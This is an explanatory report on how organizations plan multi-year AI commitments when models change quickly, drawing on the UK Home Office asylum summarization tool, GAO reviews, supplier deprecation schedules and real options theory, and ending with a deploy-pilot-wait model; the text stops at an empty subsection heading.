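# How organizations can plan multi-year AI commitments when the technology may change before deployment is finished

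## Why an AI plan can be overtaken before it is carried out

Organizations buy and build AI systems over several years, but the models in those systems change within months. A government department, for example, has to win a budget, award a contract, connect the new system to its records, train staff and write rules for its use. Planners have to decide how much to commit to in advance without knowing whether a much better model will arrive before the work ends.

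In May 2024 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, began a trial of a tool that uses a language model to summarize transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers with the tool got through a transcript 23 minutes faster than a comparison group. A second tool, which searches official notes on conditions in asylum seekers' home countries, saved 37 minutes a case. In a written answer to Parliament, the minister responsible said full rollout of the summarization tool was planned for the new year (Norris, 2025, *Asylum*). The tool went live on 27 April 2026, almost two years after the trial began (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*).

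A system's *lead time* is the time from the decision to commit until the system is in full use. The Home Office's was about two years, counted generously from the first trial, and that is ordinary. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, reviewed 13 federal AI purchases in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Leaders at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told GAO that awarding a contract alone can take two years, and that at this pace agencies no longer buy innovation. Major US weapon programs now take over 12 years to deliver a first capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026).

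The Home Office trial was a *pilot*, a limited test that an organization pays for mainly to learn and can stop at a bounded cost. Sixty caseworkers had the tool for eight weeks, and the department could have stopped there. Full rollout was a *commitment*, a decision that an organization can't reverse without losing money, time or standing. Whatever the department had spent by then on connecting the tool to its files and preparing its staff was a *sunk cost*, because cancelling the plan would not recover it. During the pilot, technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it and withdrew the 9% that were inaccurate or had gaps. That review was a *safeguard*, which is any test, limit, monitoring duty or rule meant to prevent harm from an AI system.

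The *frontier* is the most capable AI that anyone can buy or use at a given time. Both asylum tools use GPT-4o, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a critical briefing by a campaigner at the Open Rights Group and a co-author at SOAS University of London. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the month the pilot began, when it was close to the frontier. By April 2026 it was well behind. The summarization tool therefore entered service with some *obsolescence*, the loss of a system's value because something better, cheaper or still supported has replaced it.

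### Four ways a plan falls behind

The most familiar way for an AI plan to be overtaken is that a better system appears. A senior official at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole US government, told GAO that agencies should avoid committing to the AI equivalents of AltaVista or Ask Jeeves, early search engines that lost out to Google. The old system still works, though, and the Home Office's would still save the same 23 minutes. The loss is the extra time a newer model would save, less the cost of switching, and for a given task that may be small.

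A plan can also be overtaken when the same performance becomes much less expensive. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the price of matching the older GPT-4 on a set of doctoral-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across other tasks and levels of performance, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, though the steepest drops were recent and may not last. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five to ten times a year. Even at five, an agency that fixes its price per use for two years would by the end be paying 25 times the going rate for the same output. This applies only to the model's share of the bill, and only if the agency is content with the old level of performance. GSA officials told GAO that new versions of leading models often cost much more. An agency may also find that it can get a similar tool at no extra charge. The British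 government built a chat assistant called Redbox for its civil servants and retired it in December 2025. Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far* reports that similar tools had come with Microsoft packages the government had already bought.

A supplier can also withdraw a model before the plan is carried out. Most organizations use a model by sending requests to a supplier's computers, and those requests fail once the supplier switches the model off. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its general models. It released GPT-5 in August 2025 and will shut it down on 11 December 2026, 16 months later. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice; the company retired Claude Opus 4.1 after 12 months and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 14. If a program takes two years to launch and specifies one of these models on its first day, the model will be shut down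 before the launch.

The Home Office's summarization tool runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to the Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment*. Microsoft listed the first version of GPT-4o for retirement on 1 October 2026, with GPT-5.1 as the replacement. If the tool used that version, the department had about five months from launch to choose a new model, test it and move to it. The date also depends on which Microsoft cloud a customer uses. On its cloud for the US government, Microsoft suggests GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-5.1 as the successor to GPT-4o and supports it until October 2027, a year longer than on its commercial service.

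The fourth way, and the hardest to notice, is that the model changes while the safeguards stay the same. Shortly before launch, in an answer to a parliamentary question of April 2026, the Home Office's *Asylum* still gave the error rates from the 2024 pilot. The 9% figure was measured using one model and one set of instructions on one batch of transcripts. If GPT-5.1 replaces that model, the error rate may well be lower, but nobody will know until someone measures it again. The finding that 23% of users lacked full confidence in the summaries is even weaker, because it is based on 26 survey responses, which makes the 23% about six people.

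The safeguards around the tool had also changed. In the pilot, specialists screened every summary. For live use, Norris points to caseworkers' duty to read all the evidence, regular quality checks, and feedback arrangements that were still "being set out" on launch day. Alsherif and Deen object that caseworkers have no duty to check a summary against its transcript. Both statements can be true, because a person can read all the documents without comparing them line by line. An outdated test is harder to notice than a withdrawn model, because a withdrawn model returns an error message, while a test written for the old model can keep producing passes.

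### The cost of waiting

These are all reasons to wait, but an organization that waits forgoes any time AI would have saved in the meantime. If the pilot's saving holds at scale, the Home Office spent about 380 more hours reading than it needed to for every 1,000 cases it decided without the summarization tool. The saving may not hold, because participants logged their own times and the department chose the two offices for their availability.

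The larger danger is waiting for a *capability leap* that does not come. A capability leap is an advance in frontier AI large enough to change which system, supplier or safeguard an organization would choose. If a system available today would yield £1 million a year, it would yield £6 million over six years, ignoring purchase costs. A better system that arrived in two years would have only four years left to run, so it would have to yield £1.5 million a year to match that total. If there is an even chance that the better system arrives, and the organization would otherwise adopt the old one after two years, the better system would have to yield £2 million a year. Waiting two years therefore makes sense only for an organization that expects value to roughly double, which is much harder to achieve than doubling a benchmark score.

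New systems also disappoint. VA tried a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thinking, and retired it in January 2023 before it entered production. Officials told GAO that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost.

Waiting gives an organization access to better AI systems developed elsewhere, but it does not improve the organization's own ability to use them. Tewari (2026) draws this distinction in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a theoretical paper by an investor in AI companies. As long as AI keeps improving, next year's systems will be better than this year's, so a manager who considers that enough reason to wait now will have the same reason to wait every year.

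### What two years do to a capability measure

Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every D months and a program has a lead time of L months. By launch the measure will have grown by a factor of

2^(L/D)

A lead time of 24 months and a doubling time of 6 months give four doublings, or a 16-fold increase, but other values give very different results.

| Lead time | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 12 months |
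|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 12 months | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 24 months | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| 60 months | 32,768 | 1,024 | 32 |

The gap grows exponentially with lead time, so halving a 24-month lead time cuts the gap from a factor of 16 to a factor of 4. A model's lead time runs from the day it is chosen to the day of launch, which can be much shorter than the whole program. An agency that waits until month 18 of a 24-month program to choose its model launches one doubling behind, a factor of 2. The gap keeps widening after launch if nobody replaces the model, and three years into service the 24-month program has reached the bottom row of the table.

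A system built on the newer model would not be worth 16 times as much, let alone 1,024 times. One reason is that the growth factor depends on what is measured. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 25-fold over two years. Chip performance per dollar grows about 2.2-fold in two years. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities rises in a straight line, by 14 points a year, or 28 over two years. None of these figures measures a system's value in pounds or hours.

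The work also limits how much time a better model can save. The Home Office tool saved 23 minutes per transcript, or 32%, so a caseworker without it spent about 72 minutes. A summary so good that nobody opened the transcript would save all 72 minutes, roughly three times the present gain, and a model 16 or 1,000 times as capable could save no more on that step. The true limit is lower because caseworkers must still read the evidence. But a modest improvement might be worth more than several earlier doublings in capability combined if it cut the share of faulty summaries from 9% to a level at which nobody needed to screen them.

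An agency can plan for fast growth if the growth is predictable. If a measure reliably doubled every six months, the agency could estimate today what it will be able to buy at launch, and could budget for a new model every year much as it budgets for laptops. It can also plan for most model withdrawals, because suppliers publish the dates. Planning is harder when the doubling time is uncertain, as in the 24-month row of the table, where growth ranges from 4-fold to 64-fold. It is harder still when the trend changes. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without that ability gained 6 points a year. A planner who extended the slower rate over two years would have expected a gain of 12 points, when the actual gain was 28. The Home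 Office began the second phase of its summarization pilot in September 2024, the same month that OpenAI introduced these models.

### What ages quickly and what ages slowly

The model is the first part of a program to become obsolete, and other parts become obsolete with it. Some customers fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples, and OpenAI shuts down these versions on the same schedule as the underlying model. Prompts, the written instructions that steer a model, are tied to the supplier as well as to the model. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would end its stored, reusable prompts on 30 November, along with Agent Builder, its tool for assembling automated workflows. Suppliers also change the technical interface. Anthropic removed the temperature setting, which controls how varied a model's output is, from the October 2026 version of its interface, and software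 that still sends it gets an error.

A new model hardly affects other parts of a plan, such as access to data. Officials who ran the more established programs told GAO that the government should prioritize owning its data over acquiring algorithms. FEMA, the US disaster agency, bought a system that assesses storm damage from aerial images but could not share the results with state partners because it had not secured the rights when it awarded the contract, and a later model would not have fixed that.

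Evaluation sets, which are collections of test cases with known good answers, last in the same way. The Home Office could use the transcripts and verdicts from its specialist review to test any successor to GPT-4o, if it kept them in its own files. (OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its own hosted evaluation service.) Staff knowledge can even outlast the product. When the central team retired Redbox, the Department for Business and Trade kept its own version, which *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes as the result of two years' work with civil servants who handle sensitive material.

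Legal authority may be the part of a plan that goes out of date most slowly. The Open Rights Group published a legal opinion in March 2026 that the asylum tools are probably unlawful, and Alsherif and Deen want the government to suspend them and publish full data-protection and equality assessments. The Home Office says in its evaluation that the equality assessments are complete and show compliance. A stronger model will not settle this dispute. Legal terms can still become outdated, though, and VA officials told GAO that their department's standard contract language for AI already was.

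The Home Office could have settled its data access, legal basis and test cases in 2024 and chosen the model shortly before launch. It is less clear whether it could have done so at a reasonable cost, because a system that accepts any model is harder to build than one made for a single model. Tewari ends with the same problem for companies. Planners of any program that runs longer than the life of a model have to decide what to commit to now, what to learn now and what to leave open.

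## What real options theory says about waiting, staging and abandoning

### When a later start finishes sooner

Waiting can make sense even when nothing about the future is uncertain. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, showed this in December 1999 with a half-joking paper that took them two days to write. They were astronomers at the University of Arizona, and they considered a researcher who can afford one computer and has to run one long calculation on it. They assumed that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law. If the calculation would take T months on today's machine, and the researcher waits w months before buying, the answer arrives after

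w + T·2^(−w/18)

months. Take a calculation of 60 months. A researcher who waits 22 months gets a machine 2.3 times as fast, runs the job in 26 months and finishes after 48, a year ahead of a colleague who started at once. The exact date hardly matters. A wait of 12 months gives a finish after 50 months, and a wait of 30 months gives 49. But someone who waits 52 months has gained nothing over the colleague.

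Each month of waiting delays the start by a month and shortens the run by nearly 4%. On a 60-month job, the first month of waiting saves 2.3 months of running time, more than twice the delay. On a 20-month job, it saves less than a month. The two effects balance at 18/ln 2, or about 26 months, so anyone with a shorter job should start immediately. Astronomers took the rule seriously. *Computational Asteroseismology* cites it when discussing what should follow a purpose-built parallel computer, because processor speeds had quadrupled soon after the builders finished the machine.

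For any other doubling time D, the threshold is 1.44 × D, and only work that better AI would speed up counts toward it. If AI doubled in speed every six months, the threshold would be just under nine months. An agency planning a 24-month program should then wait if all of the work would get faster. If 18 of those months go to steps that a better model wouldn't speed up, such as winning a budget or awarding a contract, only the other six count, and the agency should start now.

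The calculation also depends on the researcher having to use one machine for the whole job. If she could move the job to the fastest machine on the market every month, at no extra cost, she should start at once, and she would finish in 31 months rather than 48. Organizations that rent their models can switch more easily than the astronomers could, although switching is rarely free.

Kennedy applied the same reasoning to a space trip of six light years to Barnard's Star. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his result that, with growth of 1.4% a year, travelers should leave in about 635 years, for a journey of 145 years. Those who left much earlier would see a faster ship pass them. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, described an "incentive trap", in which each generation stays at home because it expects the next to travel faster. He resolved this by noting that the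 total time to arrival, including the wait, has a minimum, so waiting past a certain date only delays arrival. The gains from waiting also shrink as journeys get shorter. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) considers light-driven sails that could reach Alpha Centauri in 20 years. On a trip that short, waiting a year brings arrival forward only if speeds are rising by more than about 5% a year, and they can't rise past the speed of light.

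Everything so far assumes a known growth rate. Kennedy thought a sudden departure from the trend was unlikely, and in a closing paragraph quoted by Centauri Dreams, he called it wrong to delay in the hope of a breakthrough. *Simulations* (2012), which discusses when not to run a computation, gives the opposite warning that Moore's law is an extrapolation and will fail at some point. Anyone planning AI purchases has to allow for both a breakthrough and an end to the trend.

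### The option to wait

A *real option* is the right, but not the obligation, to invest in, expand, delay or abandon a project later. The name comes from financial options, which give their holder the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) calculated the value of the right to delay. Their opening example is a canal through Everglades National Park. The government can't undo the canal once it is built, but if it waits, it can still build next year, so it should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin.

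Suppose an agency can buy an AI system for £10 million. The system will be worth £15 million if no capability leap comes in the next year and £7 million if one does, and the agency thinks the two are equally likely. The average value is £11 million, so deploying now gains £1 million on average. The usual rule, *net present value*, is to add up all future benefits and costs in today's money and proceed if the total is positive. By that rule, the agency should go ahead.

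If the agency waits a year, it will know whether the leap has happened before it chooses a system. It can then buy the old system and net £5 million if there has been no leap, or buy a new one and net, say, £8 million if there has. The average is £6.5 million, worth £5.9 million today at a discount rate of 10%. These figures leave out the extra year of use the agency gets by starting now, so deploying now is better only if that year is worth more than £4.9 million, nearly a third of the system's total value in the good case.

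The answer changes a lot with the odds (all amounts in £ million):

| Chance of a leap within the year | Net value of deploying now | Net value of waiting | What the extra year of use must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 4.5 | Nothing |
| 10% | 4.2 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| 25% | 3.0 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 5.9 | 4.9 |

A system worth £15 million over six years earns an average of £2.5 million a year. If the extra year is worth that much, the agency should deploy now if it thinks the chance of a leap is below about 28%, and wait if it thinks the chance is higher.

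Most of the £5.9 million value of waiting comes from being able to buy the new system, which accounts for £3.6 million. The other £2.3 million comes from being able to buy the old system once the danger has passed. Waiting would be worth only £2.3 million to an agency that couldn't use the new system, perhaps because its security rules did not yet allow it, so that agency should deploy now.

Waiting a year is also worth less if the uncertainty remains afterward. If another leap is just as likely in the following year, the old system still nets only £1 million at that point, and the one-year wait is worth £4.1 million rather than £5.9 million. The value falls further if a later leap could overtake the new system too.

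### How high the hurdle should be

McDonald and Siegel (1986) treated the general case, in which a project's value changes continuously and the firm can invest at any time. The symbols used here are those used for their result in Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the textbook that made the subject standard.

Call the value of the project V and its fixed cost I. V grows at an average rate of α a year, and random shocks move it around that trend. The size of the shocks is σ, the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change; McDonald and Siegel put σ for the stock market at 0.2. The discount rate is r. The firm picks a threshold C and invests when V first reaches it. A pound that the firm will receive on that day is worth (V/C)^β today, where

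β = 1/2 − α/σ² + √[(α/σ² − 1/2)² + 2r/σ²]

A large β means that distant payoffs lose their value quickly. The plan as a whole is therefore worth (C − I)·(V/C)^β. Raising C increases the profit, C − I, but pushes it further away. The best compromise is

C = I·β/(β − 1)

so the firm should invest when value exceeds cost by the multiple β/(β − 1). With a discount rate of 10%, the multiple comes out as follows:

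| Uncertainty (σ) | Value falls 5% a year | No trend | Value grows 2.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

For a project that costs £10 million and whose value grows 2.5% a year, the firm should wait until the project is worth about £15 million when σ is 0.1 and £24 million when it is 0.3. The 1.3 in the top row comes from steady growth alone, which is a reason to delay even without uncertainty, as in the earlier wait calculation. If V grew faster than r, waiting would always be better and the firm would never invest. Growth here means growth in the project's value to the firm, not in benchmark scores.

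Uncertainty raises the hurdle because a firm that waits can gain from good surprises and avoid bad ones. If V collapses, the firm doesn't invest, and it is no worse off than if V had slipped a little. If V soars, the firm invests and takes the whole gain, so larger shocks make waiting more valuable. McDonald and Siegel's rule of thumb for a project with no trend is that when σ² equals the discount rate, the firm should wait until value is twice cost. They also found that the right to invest in a project that would only break even today can be worth 25% of the project's cost.

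Nobody knows the volatility σ for an AI system in a government office, and an estimate could easily be off by half. Such an error matters less than it seems, because the plan's value changes slowly near the best threshold. If the best threshold is 2.4 times cost, a firm that invests at 1.8 or 3 times cost loses at most about 6% of the option's value, while a firm that invests as soon as it breaks even loses all of it.

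The hurdle is lower if the product could become worthless during the wait. McDonald and Siegel considered an innovator who faces this risk because someone else may launch a better or cheaper version first. They showed that a yearly chance of such a loss has the same effect as adding that chance to the discount rate. With a 20% chance, the multiple of 2.4 falls to about 1.6. The prospect of a leap in AI capability can therefore be a reason to wait or to hurry. It favors waiting for an agency that buys AI for its own use, because the agency can buy the better system when it comes. A company that plans to sell a product built on today's models may lose its market to the same leap, so waiting mostly means giving up income it could have earned before then. A company racing rivals is in a similar position.

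### Staging, expanding, switching and abandoning

Most organizations can spend in stages rather than buy everything or nothing. *Real Options*, a primer from Columbia Business School, describes a staged investment as a chain of options, in which each payment buys the right to make the next one or to stop.

In the £10 million example, again with even odds of a leap, the agency could spend £2 million now on preparation and decide about the other £8 million in a year. If the preparation would serve the new system as well as the old, this plan is worth £5.7 million, only £0.2 million less than waiting, and the agency is a year further along with the preparation. If the preparation fits only the old system, the plan is worth £4.8 million. The agency should therefore begin with work that any model would need, such as gaining access to data and collecting test cases.

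An option to expand lets an organization start small and grow if the start goes well. Suppose an agency's national rollout is equally likely to gain £4 million or lose £3 million. Rolling out immediately is worth £0.5 million on average. A trial in one office might lose £0.5 million by itself, but if it shows which outcome to expect, the agency can skip a bad rollout a year later, which makes the trial worth £1.3 million overall.

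The usual illustration of an option to switch is a power station that can burn more than one fuel. It costs more to build, so the owner has to judge whether the flexibility is worth the extra cost. The AI equivalent is a *modular design*, in which each part, including the AI model, can be replaced separately. Suppose the new system in the example costs £10 million and is worth £18 million. An agency that has already deployed the old system could scrap it and pay the full cost of the new one, but it would give up £7 million to gain £8 million, and the option to do so is worth only about £0.5 million today. If a modular design cut the cost of changing over to £4 million, the option would be worth £3.2 million. Deploying now would then net £4.2 million, plus the value of the extra year of use. If that year is worth £2.5 million, deploying now beats waiting, provided the modular design adds less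 than about £0.8 million to the original cost.

All the other options depend on the right to abandon. After a leap, the agency in the staged plan would have to spend £8 million to finish a system worth £7 million. If it finishes anyway because it has already spent £2 million, it gets £0.7 million from a plan that would have been worth at least £4.8 million. That is no better than committing the full £10 million at the start.

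### Which generations to buy

AI buyers face a series of new models rather than a single improvement. Grenadier and Weiss (1997), in *Investment in technological innovations*, modeled a firm that doesn't know when the next innovation will come or how profitable it will be. In their model, a firm that adopts one generation learns from it and can make better use of the next. The firm can follow one of four strategies. It can buy every generation, buy the present one and keep it when the next appears, leapfrog by skipping the present one and buying its successor, or lag by waiting until the successor is out and then buying the older version.

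A firm that is content with an older version can lag, buying it for less once a successor is on sale. The steep price falls that Epoch AI measured make this attractive for routine work. Leapfrogging, or skipping a generation, suits a firm when the current generation is not quite good enough and the next is close. But the firm gives up what it would have learned from the generation it skips, so it gets less from the next one. In Grenadier and Weiss's model, a firm may therefore be right to buy a system it expects to be overtaken. The best choice also depends on what the firm bought before, so two firms with the same forecast can be right to choose differently.

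### Options that nobody lets lapse

These values all depend on an organization stopping when it should. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argued that companies often can't, and that an investment they can't bring themselves to abandon isn't a real option, however many stages it has.

Adner and Levinthal describe holding a financial option as "wait and see". The holder of a share option can't influence the share price, can check it at any time, and has a contract that expires on a known date. Developing a new technology is "act and see", because the results depend on what the company does, its progress has no market price, and there is no expiry date. An AI program has elements of both. An agency doesn't control when a better model comes out, but it can see when one has. Whether its staff get any use from the tool depends on how well the agency introduces it.

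Their central argument is the "impossibility of proving failure". If a trial goes badly, the company learns that one team missed its targets with a certain budget by a certain date, but not whether the team would have failed with more money, another design or different customers. The argument is especially strong for AI, because a team whose tool failed in 2024 can say that the 2026 model would succeed, and it will often be right.

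People inside an organization also see the same project differently. For an executive with twenty projects, dropping one is routine. The manager of that project may know little about the other nineteen and has a career at stake. Adner and Levinthal call this the difference between "holding the option" and "being the option". Managers at one technology company told them about a "death row" of projects that the company had formally agreed to end but that kept getting reprieves.

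Adner and Levinthal recommend being rigid about exits from the start, with strict deadlines, fixed milestones and a narrow market. For an AI project, this means planning an *off-ramp*, a point fixed in advance at which the organization can drop the project or a component of it. Organizations can stop in time, as the US Department of Veterans Affairs did with its suicide-risk tool. Adner and Levinthal admit that a company that sticks to its exit rules will sometimes close a project that had found something valuable by chance. They conclude that options reasoning suits well-defined investments, such as a factory abroad or a license, better than open-ended research.

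McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, replied that this definition is far too narrow. A company can also change a project's scale or direction, and those choices have value even if it never abandons the project. They objected in particular to fixing the exit criteria in advance, because the company knows least at that point and may later learn that the criteria were wrong. They also listed other ways to stop a failing project, such as having someone other than the person who started it evaluate it, stating a spending limit in public or changing the manager. They cite a study of the baggage system at Denver's airport, in which comparing the project with earlier expectations was only one part of how the organization changed course.

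Their main example is a company that wanted to offer Bluetooth, then a new short-range wireless technology, in public places. In 2001 its team planned a large investment in software, assuming that millions of people would own suitable devices within three years. After McGrath advised them, the team planned to start in small markets, where customers would pay the company to solve a proven problem using Bluetooth as it then was. The company later closed the venture and moved what was left into an existing business, which was easier because it had sunk less money. McGrath is describing her own advice here, but the case also gives some support to Adner and Levinthal, because much of the benefit came from being able to stop without losing much money.

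Kogut and Kulatilaka (2004), in *Real options pricing and organizations*, were more hopeful. They suggested that companies do badly over time if they ignore options, and that organizations therefore invent rules of thumb to counter their managers' biases. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *Real options and real tradeoffs*, replied that their critics had treated a real tradeoff as merely a problem of implementation. In their view, a company that makes it easy to end projects will lose some discoveries, even if it is well managed.

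Adner and Levinthal seem to be right about AI pilots, at least those meant to decide on one rollout. A team can always use the excuse that a better model is coming to keep going, so if an agency lets the team revise its exit criteria as it learns, the pilot may never meet them. McGrath and colleagues' point about learning still matters, and an agency could address it by closing the pilot on the agreed date and letting the team propose what it has discovered as a new project with its own budget.

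Slow abandonment isn't always a mistake, though. McDonald and Siegel note that their analysis also covers scrapping a project. Because scrapping is irreversible too, an owner should keep a mildly disappointing project going for a while in case it recovers. McGrath and colleagues report that companies hold on to weak investments longer than the net present value rule would suggest, and they count this as a sign of options reasoning. Adner and Levinthal, by contrast, expected companies that really use options to abandon projects earlier and more often. An outsider can't tell whether managers who keep a weak project running are waiting sensibly or are unable to stop, unless they wrote down beforehand what would make them stop.

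### How far companies use the theory

Few large companies in Scandinavia use real options methods. *The use of real option theory in Scandinavia's largest companies* (Horn, Kjærland and colleagues, 2015) surveyed the finance chiefs of the 1,500 largest companies in Norway, Denmark and Sweden. Of those who answered, 6% used real options and 74% used net present value. Seventy percent said they were not familiar with real options. Use was more common in energy and biotechnology, and in companies that spend heavily on equipment and research. Finance chiefs who knew the methods said complexity was the main obstacle to using them.

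An earlier American survey gave a much higher figure. Graham and Harvey surveyed finance chiefs in 1999, and 27% of the 392 who replied said they always or almost always took a project's real options into account. *Strategic Investment Decision-Making*, which reports the figure, notes a response rate of 9%. It also reports an argument from the theory's supporters that managers understand the term in different ways and may weigh their options without a formula. A manager who holds back half a budget until the trial results are in is using a real option, even if she doesn't report it as one in a survey.

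Scholars disagree about whether such informal use is enough. Sakhartov (2026), in *Real options theory*, argues that only a few of the theory's predictions follow from verbal reasoning and that most need formal models. In the wipe-out case, for example, few people would guess that one kind of risk raises the hurdle while another lowers it. *Deepening the real options debate*, a recent article in the *Strategic Management Journal*, says the 2004 exchange left the impression that real options had lost, and that their use in management research then began to stagnate. It defends real options as a way to plan a sequence of decisions while allowing for learning and managers' biases.

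Evidence that the methods improve results is thin. *Relative exploration orientation and real options reasoning*, a survey study, found that companies that reason this way have lower downside risk, but only if they adopt the whole set of practices. A survey can't show that the practices caused the difference. McGrath and colleagues cite a 2000 study that found no such reduction in risk among companies expanding abroad. *25 Years of Real Option Empirical Research in Management* concludes that researchers still don't know which biases affect how managers use their options, and Adner and Levinthal's objection depends on the answer.

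## A model of the choice between deploying, piloting and waiting for AI

An organization that wants to use AI has to choose between deploying a system now, running a pilot and waiting. Tewari compared these options in one model in September 2026. He works for Omega Venture Partners, an AI investment firm, and discloses that he may hold investments whose value the subject could affect. His paper has no data from real companies, but readers can check its arithmetic, and it lists the quantities a planner would have to estimate.

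### The value of each choice

The model has two dates, which are easiest to think of as this year and next. In each year, a firm that is running an AI system earns a surplus of

A·k·m

where A is the importance of the task and k is the organization's own ability to use AI, which includes usable data, trained staff and a way of checking the output. The frontier, m, stands for how useful the best available AI is to the firm, so a fall in price raises m just as a more capable model does. Because k multiplies m, a better model adds more surplus at a firm that knows how to use it.

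Today's frontier is m0 and the firm's present ability is k0. Next year's frontier is M, which the firm doesn't know yet but expects to be μ on average. Full deployment costs I, all of it sunk. Money that arrives next year is worth δ times as much as money today.

A firm that deploys now pays I and earns a surplus in both years. Running the system also teaches it something, which raises its ability by d. But the firm built its system around this year's AI, and the system may not get the full benefit of next year's. *Upgrade capture*, written ρ, is the share of later frontier improvement that an installed system can absorb without repeating its implementation cost. Next year the system performs as if the frontier were

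m0 + ρ(M − m0)

With ρ = 0 it stays as it was on its first day, and with ρ = 1 it is always as good as a new one. The value of deploying is this year's surplus, less the cost, plus next year's expected surplus:

D = A·k0·m0 − I + δ·A·(k0 + d)·[m0 + ρ(μ − m0)]

A firm that waits pays nothing now. Next year it sees M and deploys only if the surplus would exceed the cost, so it can never lose money:

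W = δ × average of max(A·k0·M − I, 0)

A firm that runs a pilot pays p and earns nothing from it this year, but its ability rises by ℓ. It then has the same choice next year as the firm that waited:

P = −p + δ × average of max(A·(k0 + ℓ)·M − I, 0)

In Grenadier and Weiss's model, a firm learns by adopting a technology. Tewari's firm can learn before it adopts.

### The baseline example

In Tewari's example, A and m0 are 1, k0 is 0.8, I is 2 and δ is 0.95. Deployment raises ability by 0.2, while the pilot raises it by 0.4 and costs 0.12. If one unit is £1 million, the system costs £2 million and earns £800,000 in its first year, and the pilot costs £120,000.

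Suppose the firm expects AI to be 80% more useful next year, so μ is 1.8. The formula for deploying then reduces to

D = −0.25 + 0.76ρ

With an upgrade capture (ρ) of 0.2, deploying is worth −0.098, piloting 0.117 and waiting 0.014, so the firm should run the pilot. With an upgrade capture of 0.8, deploying is worth 0.358, more than either piloting or waiting. Deploying and piloting are worth the same when −0.25 + 0.76ρ = 0.117, which is at an upgrade capture of about 0.48.

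The pilot does well because it lowers the level the frontier must reach for deployment to pay for itself next year, from 2.5 (2 divided by 0.8) to 1.67 (2 divided by 1.2). Under Tewari's assumptions about the spread of outcomes, the frontier has about a 5% chance of passing 2.5 and a 57% chance of passing 1.67.

His formulas give the following values for slower and faster progress:

| Expected frontier next year | Deploying, ρ = 0.2 | Deploying, ρ = 0.8 | Piloting | Waiting | ρ at which deploying becomes best |
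|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −0.174 | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 | 0.66 |
| 1.8 | −0.098 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 | 0.48 |
| 2.4 | 0.016 | 0.814 | 0.726 | 0.160 | 0.73 |

The hurdle in the last column falls and then rises. When expected progress goes from 1.4 to 1.8, an upgradable system has more improvement to capture, so deploying becomes easier to justify. When it goes from 1.8 to 2.4, the value of the pilot rises by 0.61, while the value of a deployed system rises by only 0.27 if it captures 48% of the improvement and by 0.57 if it captures all of it. At 2.4, a firm that ran the pilot has a 92% chance of deploying next year, and it would then get all of the improvement. Better prospects for AI can therefore be a reason to put off full deployment, which Tewari calls the "AI waiting paradox". He doesn't claim that the hurdle always follows this U-shape.

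### How much improvement real systems capture

One company's records allow a rough estimate of its ρ. Verint sells a question-answering system, mainly for call-center staff, that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The system ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic was about to withdraw. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint tested possible replacements. The most accurate, Claude 4.5 Haiku, raised the share of correct answers on the company's own test set by about 13 percentage points, but it was not available in every region where Verint has customers. Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work, which raised the share by about 10 points. On this test set, the system therefore captured about three quarters of the available improvement, and a public test set gives nearly the same fraction.

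That estimate probably overstates Verint's share of the full frontier, because Verint compared only models that had passed its checks on cost, privacy and licensing. The margins of error are also wide, from 4 to 16 points for Qwen3-32B. But the new model was cheaper, and a lower price also counts as an improvement in Tewari's model.

The work needed to upgrade depends heavily on how the system uses its model. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved software off models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had withdrawn. Applications that only send prompts needed a median of 6 new lines of code, compared with 63 for those in which the model operates other tools, 155 for those that search a collection of documents and 693 for those built on a fine-tuned model. The fine-tuning figure comes from only 62 applications, and a smaller, hand-checked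 sample gave 224 to 411 lines for the three more complex types. Still, a firm that fine-tunes should assume a lower ρ than one that only writes prompts.

A design that permits upgrades doesn't ensure that anyone will make them. Kim estimates that 82% of these changes came after the supplier had switched the old model off. Projects with an intermediate software layer, which lets developers swap models in one place, made 70% of their changes late, against 72% for projects without one. Many of these applications may not have been in active use, and a hospital would presumably watch its systems more closely than a volunteer watches a side project. But ρ also depends on whether the organization has kept staff and money for upgrades.

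### When a pilot is worth its price

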